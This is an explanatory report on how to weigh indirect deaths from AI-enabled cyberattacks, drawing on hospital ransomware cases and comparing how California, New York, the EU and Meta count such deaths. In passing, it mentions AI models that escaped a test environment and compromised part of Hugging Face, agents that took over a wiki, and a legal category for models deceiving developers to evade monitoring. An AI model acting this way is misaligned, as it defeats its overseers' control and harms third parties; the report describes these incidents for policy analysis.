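# Weighing Indirect Deaths from AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Against Direct Harms

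## What direct and second-order harm mean in a cyberattack

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into computer systems, to steal what they hold or to stop them working. The usual losses are money and data. People sometimes die as well, usually because the attack cut off a service they needed, such as a hospital's blood tests or electricity. AI models that write code and find flaws in software can help attackers, so the companies that build these models and the governments that oversee them try to judge how much harm a model could add. They also have to decide how to treat deaths caused by the loss of a service.

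### From an AI model to a death

The chain starts with an attacker who has an AI model. In July 2025, criminals used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree*. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The campaign fits the definition of AI misuse in Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), which is the use of a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. The attackers threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt the files, so the campaign was a theft rather than an outage.

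The chain continues only if a system that people depend on stops. Ransomware, software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays, can cause this. On 3 June 2024, it hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other pathology for the National Health Service (NHS) in London. The attackers disabled this supplier without touching the hospitals' own machines, but NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists several hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) and primary care in six boroughs among those that lost services.

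Care is then delayed. The Independent reported more than 1,000 delayed cancer treatments, 2,000 cancelled outpatient appointments and more than 1,000 postponed operations. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) describes a more recent case that looks similar at this stage. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances, tell people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics.

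Finally, a patient dies, as happened during the Synnovis attack. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust investigated the unexpected death and found that a long wait for a blood test result was one contributing factor. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

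This chain combines the Claude campaign, which involved AI but no outage, with the Synnovis attack, which involved an outage and a death. Synnovis dates from a period that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats as earlier than any widespread use of AI by attackers. A single attack may soon involve AI, an outage and a death, since Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* describes hackers who increasingly rely on AI and who attack American health care more than any other sector.

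### Two kinds of harm

Direct harm is injury or death caused by the attack's own physical effect, not by the loss of a service. Second-order harm results when an attack removes a service that people depend on. An indirect death is a death from second-order harm, such as that of the King's College patient.

A biological attack is a clear example of direct harm. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States, and the spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The victims did not have to be sick already, and no hospital had to fail first. Deaths from a cyberattack that causes a hospital outage are second-order harm. The outage is harmless to a healthy person at home, and the number of deaths depends on who happens to need treatment that week, how far away the next hospital is, and how well the staff cope with paper and telephones.

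Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes biological and cyber misuse using a scheme from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is what follows from the event. For biological misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and loss of life. For cyber misuse, the hazard is a model that can attack computer systems, and the event is an attack. The consequences Chin lists are damage to critical infrastructure (systems whose failure endangers many people, such as hospitals, power and water), broken supply chains and international conflict. The cyber chain, unlike the biological one, stops a step or two before anybody dies, so anyone using the scheme to compare the two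 risks would first have to add the missing steps.

Sources use these terms differently. Chin calls the cyber pathway "less direct", since the harm depends on the target, but still labels cyber risk "first-order". Chin's second-order risks are unintended consequences of earlier effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. The British defence think tank RUSI instead sorts harms by victim in *Ransomware*, where first-order harms fall on the targeted organisation and its staff, second-order harms on other people and organisations, and third-order harms on society as a whole. If an attack sets fire to a factory and the fire burns a passer-by, the burn is direct harm by the definitions above, because the fire caused it, but second-order harm in RUSI's scheme, because the passer-by does not work there.

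Cyberattacks can do direct harm, though they seldom have. The clearest route is to sabotage the safety controllers that shut an industrial plant down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. An attacker who disables them and then drives the process out of range could cause an explosion. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, which it attributes to Israel. In June 2022 attackers took over the control system of a steel mill in Khuzestan, Iran, spilled molten steel and started a fire. The paper identifies only two earlier cyberattacks that caused physical destruction: Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill.

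### Speed, intent, certainty and distance

Indirect deaths are often slow, accidental, doubtful or remote, but the definition of "second-order" requires none of these traits.

A second-order death can happen sooner than a direct one. A power cut can kill somebody on a home ventilator within hours, once the battery runs down, and that death is second-order because it results from the loss of electricity. A sabotaged chemical plant might release a carcinogen that kills people living nearby twenty years later, and those deaths would be direct.

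Whether harm is direct or second-order also doesn't depend on the attacker's intent. A gang that locks a hospital's records for ransom and an enemy that locks them to kill patients do the same kind of harm. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle, and much ransomware against hospitals seems to belong there. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the attackers who triggered the spill in Khuzestan, Iran, first checked live camera footage to make sure the floor was clear, so they caused physical destruction but took some care to avoid injury. In October 2021, attackers disabled about 80% of Iran's roughly 4,300 filling stations and warned the emergency services, evidently because they foresaw second-order harm and wanted to limit it.

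Indirect deaths can be more likely than direct ones. A month-long blackout across a large region would almost surely kill people, even if nobody could identify the victims beforehand or, in many cases, afterwards. But a single attempt to cause direct harm by tampering with a safety controller may well fail.

The number of steps between an attack and a death also doesn't determine whether the harm is direct or second-order. Murray and colleagues break attacks into steps from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, running from reconnaissance to final impact. An attack on a steel mill might need most of the 14 and still do direct harm, because all of them come before the physical effect. The harm from a hospital outage is second-order, even though a single missing test might be the only step between the stopped computer and the death.

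### Counting against what would have happened anyway

Doctors can diagnose anthrax, but when a cyberattack delays a test result for too long, the patient dies of the illness that brought them to hospital, and the death looks like many others in the ward's records. To estimate the attack's contribution, an analyst has to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the attack, or without the AI model. If a patient had a 10% chance of dying with a prompt result and a 15% chance with a late one, the counterfactual risk is 10% and the delay added five percentage points.

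Counting excess deaths applies the same comparison to a group. A hospital that would normally expect 100 deaths in a month but records 104 during an outage has four excess deaths. This does not prove that the outage killed anyone, since a monthly total near 100 can easily vary by four through chance. Even if the outage did kill patients, the total does not show which ones.

The same subtraction works for AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as

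expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm per success. The figures that follow are invented, and real hospital death rates are much harder to come by. Suppose attackers without useful AI make 100 attempts on hospitals a year, 10% succeed, and each success leads on average to two deaths. The baseline risk, meaning the harm expected from attackers who have no useful AI assistance, is 100 × 0.10 × 2 = 20 deaths a year.

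Suppose an AI model raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, and expected deaths rise from 20 to 30 a year. The gain of five percentage points is an example of uplift, which means any improvement AI gives an attacker, whether in success rate, number of attacks, choice of targets or damage. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it, here 30 − 20 = 10 deaths a year.

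Marginal risk depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues use a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. A developer deciding whether to release a new model usually needs a different baseline, because attackers can already use other models. If those models already bring the success rate to 14%, the new model adds 100 × 0.01 × 2 = 2 deaths a year rather than 10. Both figures are correct for their baselines, so an assessment that gives a marginal risk without stating its baseline is hard to use.

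### Why deaths drop out of cyber risk estimates

Anterola and colleagues allow the formula to use any unit of harm, not only money, as long as the analyst fixes it in advance. Some American state laws set their thresholds in deaths and injuries as well as dollars. In practice, cyber estimates are nearly always in dollars and tend to leave out deaths.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime and arrives at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It distinguishes direct costs (money that passes to criminals, not physical harm), response costs, defence costs and indirect costs. Deaths fall under indirect costs, as the healthcare sector's equivalent of "lost revenue". The paper excludes indirect costs from its total because estimates of them rely more on subjective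 judgement.

That is a reasonable choice for a study of financial loss. But Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion total as the baseline for their own estimate of AI-enabled harm. When they explain what the figure omits, they mention intellectual property theft and reputational damage but not deaths. A reader who starts from their paper would have little reason to suspect that the figure excludes deaths.

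Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks may cost lives, especially attacks on critical infrastructure, but they count harm in US dollars "for simplicity". They group healthcare with banks and technology firms as "financially attractive and data-rich" targets, which describes hospitals by what a thief could gain from them.

Reports measure harm in dollars even in scenarios where loss of life would be hard to overlook. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days (a person-day is one person without a service for one day), but the scenario is defined by the dollar figure. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also gives its result as marginal economic damage,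 in billions of dollars a year. The trade press covers hospital breaches in the same way. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) reports an IBM estimate that ranks healthcare as the costliest industry for breaches for the thirteenth year.

Money is a useful measure of harm because it lets an analyst add fraud, extortion and lost working time in one sum, and because there is often no figure for deaths. RUSI's *Beyond the Bottom Line* describes how little data exists on ransomware's victims. But any harm the analyst omits is counted as zero. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a rise in cybercrime of only about 0.2% would add $1 billion a year. Measured in dollars, an AI model that adds $1 billion of online fraud looks the same as one that adds $1 billion of hospital outages, even though the outages put patients at risk.

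Records of past incidents may also miss indirect deaths. Hoffmann's study draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases of harm from AI, and she warns that the database favours events that grab attention because it relies on journalism. She also requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. An indirect death is likely to attract less coverage and is harder to link directly to the system. The trust made its public statement on the King's College patient in June 2025, a year after the attack.

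### The low lethality of past cyber operations

The omission may matter little if cyberattacks hardly ever kill. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber operations have been far less lethal than early theorists predicted, because their effects are often temporary and reversible and are difficult to time alongside other military action. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked communications and energy networks, but Ukraine recovered quickly. Caracas lost power only briefly during the American operation in Venezuela. They also cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to reduce the other two.

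This seems right as an account of direct harm and military usefulness, but it carries less weight for indirect deaths. Bahrami and colleagues ask whether a cyber weapon can coerce a state, and patients who die waiting for a test have little bearing on that question. "Temporary" is still relevant to indirect deaths, since a shorter outage means fewer person-days without the service. "Reversible" describes only the computers, because Synnovis could restore its systems but the patient's death was permanent. The paper also gives a reason to suspect undercounting, since it notes that a six-hour power cut is recorded as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage" because there is no accepted way to compare them.

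They also argue that AI is removing the old limits, because automated attackers could strike again faster than defenders can repair. Their evidence for repeat attacks is suggestive. In December 2023 attackers disabled about 70% of Iran's filling stations, two years after the first strike on the same network. Their case for AI's role in such campaigns is weaker. They acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign, and that AI helps defenders too, though they expect attackers to gain more for now. (Two of the five authors work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive security.) If they are right, the main effect would be longer outages, and when a power grid stays down for weeks, most of the deaths come from the loss of services that depend on it.

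## Which deaths laws and company frameworks count

Anyone counting the deaths from a blackout or a hospital outage first has to decide which ones to count. They have to choose how strong the causal link between an AI model and a death must be, and how long after the attack a death can still count. They also have to choose how many people must die before a rule applies, and whether to add up deaths from separate attacks or judge each attack alone.

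California, New York, the European Union and Meta differ on which deaths count. Their rules determine when an AI developer has to assess a risk, add safeguards or report an incident. They do not punish attackers or compensate victims. If a death falls outside a rule's definition, the developer has no duty under that rule to plan for it or report it.

### The 50-person minimum in California and New York

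The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or the model's release, would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must arise from "a single incident". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model.

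The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion.

Under this wording, guiding someone through making a pathogen is enough for a model to fall within the definition. Guiding someone through taking down a power grid seems to fall outside it, however many people die, because that person is supervising the attack. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so an attack in which a person picks the targets and then leaves the model to work alone for a day would be hard to classify.

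The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. Summaries often leave out the injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, initially gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" and includes the full wording only later. Counting injuries is important for second-order harm because a late test or operation can leave a patient permanently worse off without killing them.

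SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". On an ordinary reading, the model must be a real part of the cause, though not necessarily the decisive one. King's College Hospital's trust made roughly this kind of finding about the Synnovis attack, which it said contributed to the death of a patient. SB 53 would also require a link between the attack and a model.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a hacking forum, but showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer is not enough.

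Developers must report incidents on a separate list of "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The 50-person minimum still applies to harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of the model count if they cause even one death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured. Before the bill passed, legislators limited some of these categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

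New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally had a higher minimum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. That figure is out of date because the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its references to a single incident and a lack of human oversight. It sets a different reporting deadline from California's, giving developers 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred or have enough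 facts to reasonably believe one has.

Neither state sets a time window for deaths. The reporting deadlines run from the developer's discovery, so a death that comes to light a year after an attack could still count. But few developers are likely to be monitoring hospital records a year later.

### One death in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much lower minimum. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

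This definition applies to two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report to the Commission's AI Office. If a criminal used a leading chatbot to plan an attack, the case would usually fall under Article 55.

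The European Commission's most detailed explanation of causation is in draft guidance that covers only high-risk systems. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance was still labelled a draft on the Commission's page in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Finalising it may have become less urgent, because an amendment to the Act has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

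Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. The causation can be indirect, which the draft equates with "secondary effects". In one example, an AI system's misreading of a medical image still counts as an indirect cause of harm to the patient, even though a doctor relied on the reading and chose the wrong treatment.

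The test clearly reaches second-order harm, but the word "probably" could exclude many indirect deaths. Suppose 300 patients get their test results late, and the delay raises each one's risk of dying from 10% to 15%. About 45 of them die instead of 30, so the delay has killed about 15 people. Yet two-thirds of those who died would have died anyway, so on this evidence the delay probably made no difference to any given patient who died. The phrase "in its concrete form" may soften this if it covers a death that merely came sooner, but the draft does not explain the phrase.

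Cyber misuse also fits the draft guidance awkwardly because the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Its examples of indirect harm all involve systems that get something wrong, such as a biased filter for job applications, whereas a model that writes working ransomware for a criminal has done the task correctly. The draft does include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which might cover the criminal, but none of those examples involves misuse.

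A blackout counts under the draft's critical infrastructure category only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for instance, it might threaten lives imminently. Whether it is irreversible depends on the state of equipment, land and records. The signs include destroyed machinery with no ready replacement, contaminated water, patient data that nobody can restore, and a substation that would take years to replace. If a grid operator restores power after four days, the disruption has been reversed, even if people died during the blackout.

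For general-purpose models, a Code of Practice gives the practical detail. It is voluntary, but the Commission regards it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company that has signed the Code must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, if that involvement led to the death "directly or indirectly". It must also report if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood". The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

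"Involvement" is a more useful word than "malfunctioning" here, since a model can be involved in an attack while working as it should. But the Code is subordinate to the Act's definitions, so some doubt remains. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

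Some developers may report more than they have to. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the episode does not obviously meet Article 3(49), and notes that the Commission has not named the provision behind the filing. He points out that the Code makes filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

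The Code treats risks that have not yet caused harm differently. It requires companies to assess "cyber offence" as a systemic risk, with no minimum number of deaths. It describes this as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can add to this risk by making attacks easier, more damaging or more numerous.

### Meta's "large-scale casualties"

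SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them set their own. Many use a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from a catastrophic outcome. Meta describes a scenario that could lead to that outcome, then tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario. If it could, Meta rates the model "high" and will deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk. The top rating, "critical", applies if continued development could itself contribute, or if deployment would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

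Meta's three cyber outcomes involve cheaper or easier attacks, the automated discovery of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and large-scale fraud or extortion. Meta defines each by "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" but gives no figure for either. This gives Meta room to use judgement, but an outsider cannot tell whether 60 deaths would count as large-scale, or 600.

A model can reach the threshold through financial loss alone, without endangering anyone. This could be an advantage for hospitals, because Meta's first cyber scenario mentions ransom as a possible goal of an attack. A model that made it much cheaper to ransom hospitals might qualify because of the financial loss, even if Meta had never estimated the deaths.

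Two of Meta's general criteria could exclude indirect deaths. An outcome must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI. Criminals already attack hospitals without AI, so these attacks would meet the criterion only if AI increased their scale, enabled a new kind of attacker or lowered their cost. The outcome must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and leaves these to safety processes outside the framework. Each death is irremediable, but a year-long series of hospital attacks is gradual, and hospitals could improve their defences partway through.

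This is the closest any of these rules comes to a time window. It gives more weight to harm that people feel immediately, but doesn't set a number of days.

### A hundred hospitals and one blackout

Two invented cases show the differences. In the first, several gangs attack 100 hospitals over a year, and each attack leads to one indirect death. In the second, a single attack causes a blackout with 90 excess deaths, and nobody can tell which of the people who died would otherwise have lived. Both cases assume that the attackers used a model covered by the relevant rules, that the model made a real difference, and that the death estimates are sound. In practice, these are the hardest facts to establish.

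| Rule | 100 hospital attacks, one death each | One blackout, 90 excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | No, because each incident has one death | Yes, if the model attacked without meaningful human oversight |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | No, unless a high-risk system was involved | No, unless a high-risk system was involved |
| EU duty for general-purpose models, under the Code | Yes, for each attack | Yes, as a cyberattack and probably for the deaths |
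| Meta's framework | Possibly, through financial loss | Possibly, if 90 deaths are "large-scale" |

The hospital attacks kill 100 people in total, well above the American minimum, but no single attack comes near it. The attacks would also fall short of the $1 billion threshold, even if the law allowed their costs to be added together. At IBM's average of $6.64 million for a healthcare breach, they would cost $664 million in total, and much of that would not be property damage.

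If the gangs had stolen the model's weights, every attack that killed a patient could be a critical safety incident in California, because unauthorised access that results in one death is enough. The developer would then have up to 100 deaths to report instead of none, even though the patients and hospitals would be the same.

The Code requires the developer to report each hospital attack as a cyberattack if it is a serious breach, whether or not anyone dies. The developer may include similar incidents in the report on the first one. But the reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen. The Code calls for companies to check police reports, news coverage and incident databases, where a death that resembles others on the ward is unlikely to appear.

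The blackout, with 90 deaths, meets the 50-person minimum in both states. It would have fallen short of New York's original minimum of 100, so the amendment changes the result, but only if the model carried out the attack by itself. If a team of hackers made the main decisions and used the model as an assistant, the deaths would not meet the definition in either state.

The lack of identifiable victims is less of an obstacle before a model's release than after an attack. SB 53 refers to the death of "more than 50 people", not to named people, and before release a developer only has to judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material. After an attack, an estimate of 90 excess deaths might have a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 140, which leaves a real possibility that the true number is 50 or fewer. The definition sets no standard of proof for the number of deaths. New York's "reasonable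 belief" standard might be easier to satisfy, but estimating excess deaths could take weeks or months, and a developer would want to know much sooner whether its 72 hours had begun.

In the EU, one death is enough, and the same interval implies that the blackout very likely killed somebody. That should satisfy the Code's "reasonable likelihood", even if no victim can be named. The company's report can describe "the victim or affected group", so it could list the population that lost power. The infrastructure category would apply only if the attack did lasting damage, for example by destroying large transformers.

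Meta's scenario for a direct intrusion concerns "the compromise of an environment", in the singular. If a model helped to attack 100 hospitals and one person died at each, the scenario would therefore be hard to meet by counting those deaths. Meta defines its scenario for scams by scale, across many victims and platforms, so small losses from fraud can be added together. It has no matching scenario that adds up small numbers of deaths from separate intrusions.

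### What a single-incident rule costs

A single-incident rule makes sense because an incident has a date and a target, so a developer can tell when a deadline begins and the authorities can tell whether the developer met it. This is important in a law with penalties, which Wiley puts at up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and up to $3 million for later ones. Anyone adding up separate attacks would also have to choose a period and decide whether to group the attacks by model, developer or gang, and each choice would change the total.

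Proof would also be harder. To show that the 100 hospital deaths exceed the minimum, investigators would have to link at least 51 of them to the attacks and then to the model, and the developer could dispute every link. If they confirmed only half, the total would be 50, which is not "more than 50". With a low threshold, however, the authorities may receive more reports than they can use. The European Commission says it reads one part of its own definition narrowly because a broader reading could produce a flow of reports that require no action.

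A per-incident threshold excludes deaths spread across smaller attacks, however high the total. A thousand attacks that each killed 50 people would leave 50,000 dead without one qualifying incident. That example is extreme, but attacks on hospitals do tend to cause few deaths each, if any. A developer could forecast with some confidence that its model would add ten hospital deaths a year for as long as criminals used it, and correctly record no catastrophic risk.

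Official statistics will also leave out hospital attacks that individually fall short of the definition of a critical safety incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish combined figures on critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028, but both will count only incidents that each meet the definition.

Whether deaths and serious injuries are counted together depends on what counts as one incident, which neither state defines. The Synnovis attack hit a single supplier and disrupted several hospital trusts, so it looks like one incident, and all the resulting deaths and serious injuries would count together. A gang that did the same damage by attacking each trust separately might have caused several incidents. The 2025 extortion campaign with Claude, which affected at least 17 organisations, could be one incident or 17. The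 wording leaves some room for treating a whole campaign as one incident, because it refers to an incident "involving a frontier model" and to the model's "conduct", which could include everything the model did in the campaign. On that reading, 100 hospital attacks by one unsupervised model in one operation might qualify, but the same attacks by unconnected gangs almost certainly would not.

A legislature could keep the single-incident rule for penalties and add a lighter duty to report connected attacks together, such as those that used the same model and method within a year. Similarly, the EU's Code already lets a company cover several incidents in one report. The added duty would make a pattern of small attacks visible without treating each one as a catastrophe. Someone would still have to notice the deaths and link them to the attacks, and a hospital may have no way to tell whether a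 particular patient would otherwise have survived.

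## Deciding whether an attack caused a particular death

Investigators sometimes try to determine whether a particular patient would have lived without the attack. Whether they are a hospital's safety team, a prosecutor or the two sides of a lawsuit, they follow much the same steps. They reconstruct the timeline from charts, machine printouts, messages and interviews. They identify care that was delayed or never given, and check whether the outage was the reason. Then they work out when the test or treatment would have happened without the attack, what staff would have done next, and whether that would have saved the patient. Finally, they decide whether the attack caused the death. Their decision depends on how strong a link they require.

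### The missing monitor screen at Springhill

A lawsuit in Alabama shows these steps in the most detail. Ransomware hit Springhill Medical Center in Mobile on 9 July 2019. A week later, Teiranni Kidd went there to have her labour induced because she had high blood pressure. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born with severe brain damage and died nine months later. Kidd's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in June 2020, gives a timeline almost to the minute. It is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it.

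During labour, a monitor traces the baby's heart rate. Staff could normally follow the trace from the nurses' station as well as at the bedside. Kidd alleges that the attack cut the feed to the station and left only a paper strip beside her bed, so fewer people were watching.

The baby's heart rate trace was normal for about 22 hours. At about 9:30 am on 17 July, her heart rate began to dip repeatedly, and by 10:29 it was too fast and varied too little, which can be signs of distress. The trace has significant gaps from 10:31, and at 10:34 a nurse noted that the monitor's straps had come off. At 10:50 the nurse contacted the obstetrician to report that Kidd was fully dilated. Nobody had ordered a caesarean by the time the baby was born, at 11:23 or 11:25, with the umbilical cord around her neck.

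That left nearly two hours between the first dips and the birth. The attack made the difference only if, without it, someone at the nurses' station would have spotted the change, the obstetrician would have operated, and the operation would have come soon enough. The evidence that the obstetrician would have operated is unusually good. She texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean had she seen the readout, and wrote "This was preventable", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyberattack on Alabama hospital linked to 1st alleged ransomware death*. Kidd was suing her too, so her account needs some caution.

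It is harder to say whether the missing screen was the reason nobody alerted her. The paper strip was still there to read. At 10:10 somebody stopped the drug that strengthens contractions, which may mean that staff in the room had already noticed a problem. If so, the failure was partly that nobody called her, which can happen in a hospital with working computers. Straps can slip there too. Kidd argues that the outage removed the extra observers who would normally catch such lapses. That seems plausible, but a court would have needed evidence about how closely staff usually watched those screens.

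AP's *Suit Blames Baby’s Death on Cyberattack at Alabama Hospital* (2021) reported that the suit also claimed the hospital had not told Kidd about the attack. A second counterfactual is therefore that she hears about the outage and gives birth elsewhere. It doesn't depend on what anyone at the nurses' station would have seen, but it makes the hospital's silence a cause alongside the attack.

The hospital denied wrongdoing. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that it had stayed open because patients needed it, and that the hospital and its independent doctors had concluded it was safe to do so. In a motion, the hospital argued that any duty to inform Kidd fell on the obstetrician. The obstetrician said in court filings that she had known of the attack and believed the delivery would be safe.

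*Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reports that the two sides settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start. A month later, Kidd's lawyers told the court that the hospital had not paid and was demanding new terms. The terms are redacted in the court documents. A defendant can settle to avoid cost or publicity, so the agreement is not evidence of what caused the death.

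### The diverted ambulance in Düsseldorf

In September 2020 ransomware encrypted 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, and the emergency department closed for 13 days. On the night of 11 September, an ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal instead, about 32 kilometres away. She had an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. The diversion delayed her treatment by about an hour, according to a question from members of the state parliament, which the government answered in *Auf neuem Höchststand* (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2020). She died shortly after she arrived. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated the unknown attackers for negligent homicide.

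The timeline and the lack of care were fairly clear, so the main question was whether she could have survived with prompt treatment. After about two months, the chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that she could not have. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he said in an interview quoted in *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020). He called her medical condition the sole cause of death.

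Other accounts of the same decision make weaker claims. Cyber Law Toolkit's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)* reports the conclusion that the patient "likely would have died anyway". Teichmann (2025), in *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken*, writes that prosecutors closed the case because they could not prove the causal link with the necessary certainty.

Some invented figures show how much the three statements differ. If the woman had no chance of survival even with prompt treatment, all three are true. If the delay cut her chance from 30% with prompt treatment to 10%, she would probably have died anyway and a prosecutor still could not prove otherwise, but the delay was relevant. If it cut her chance from 60% to 40%, only Teichmann's version is true. Hartmann's own words deserve the most weight because he ran the investigation. But someone who read only Teichmann would learn that the case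 against the attackers had failed, not whether the delay had done any harm.

### The late blood test in London

HSJ (2025), a British health-service journal, first reported the King's College Hospital trust's finding on the Synnovis attack. The trust had opened a patient safety incident investigation, as it normally does after an unexpected death. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* quotes the trust's statement more fully, including where the trust lists the late blood test among "several contributing factors".

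The trust shared the findings with the family, but its public statement does not give the patient's illness, the length of the wait or the other factors. Outsiders therefore know which care was late but cannot judge what a prompt result would have changed. The word "contributing" does not establish whether the patient would have lived without the delay.

The finding is still stronger evidence than anything in the Springhill case. The trust had the patient's records, attributed the wait to the attack, and had little to gain from announcing that a delay in its own care had contributed to a death.

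### Three standards of cause

An attack is the **sole cause** of a death if it explains the death on its own. It is a **necessary cause** if the patient would not have died without it, even if other things also had to go wrong. It is a **contributing factor** if it played a real part in the death, whether or not the patient would have died anyway.

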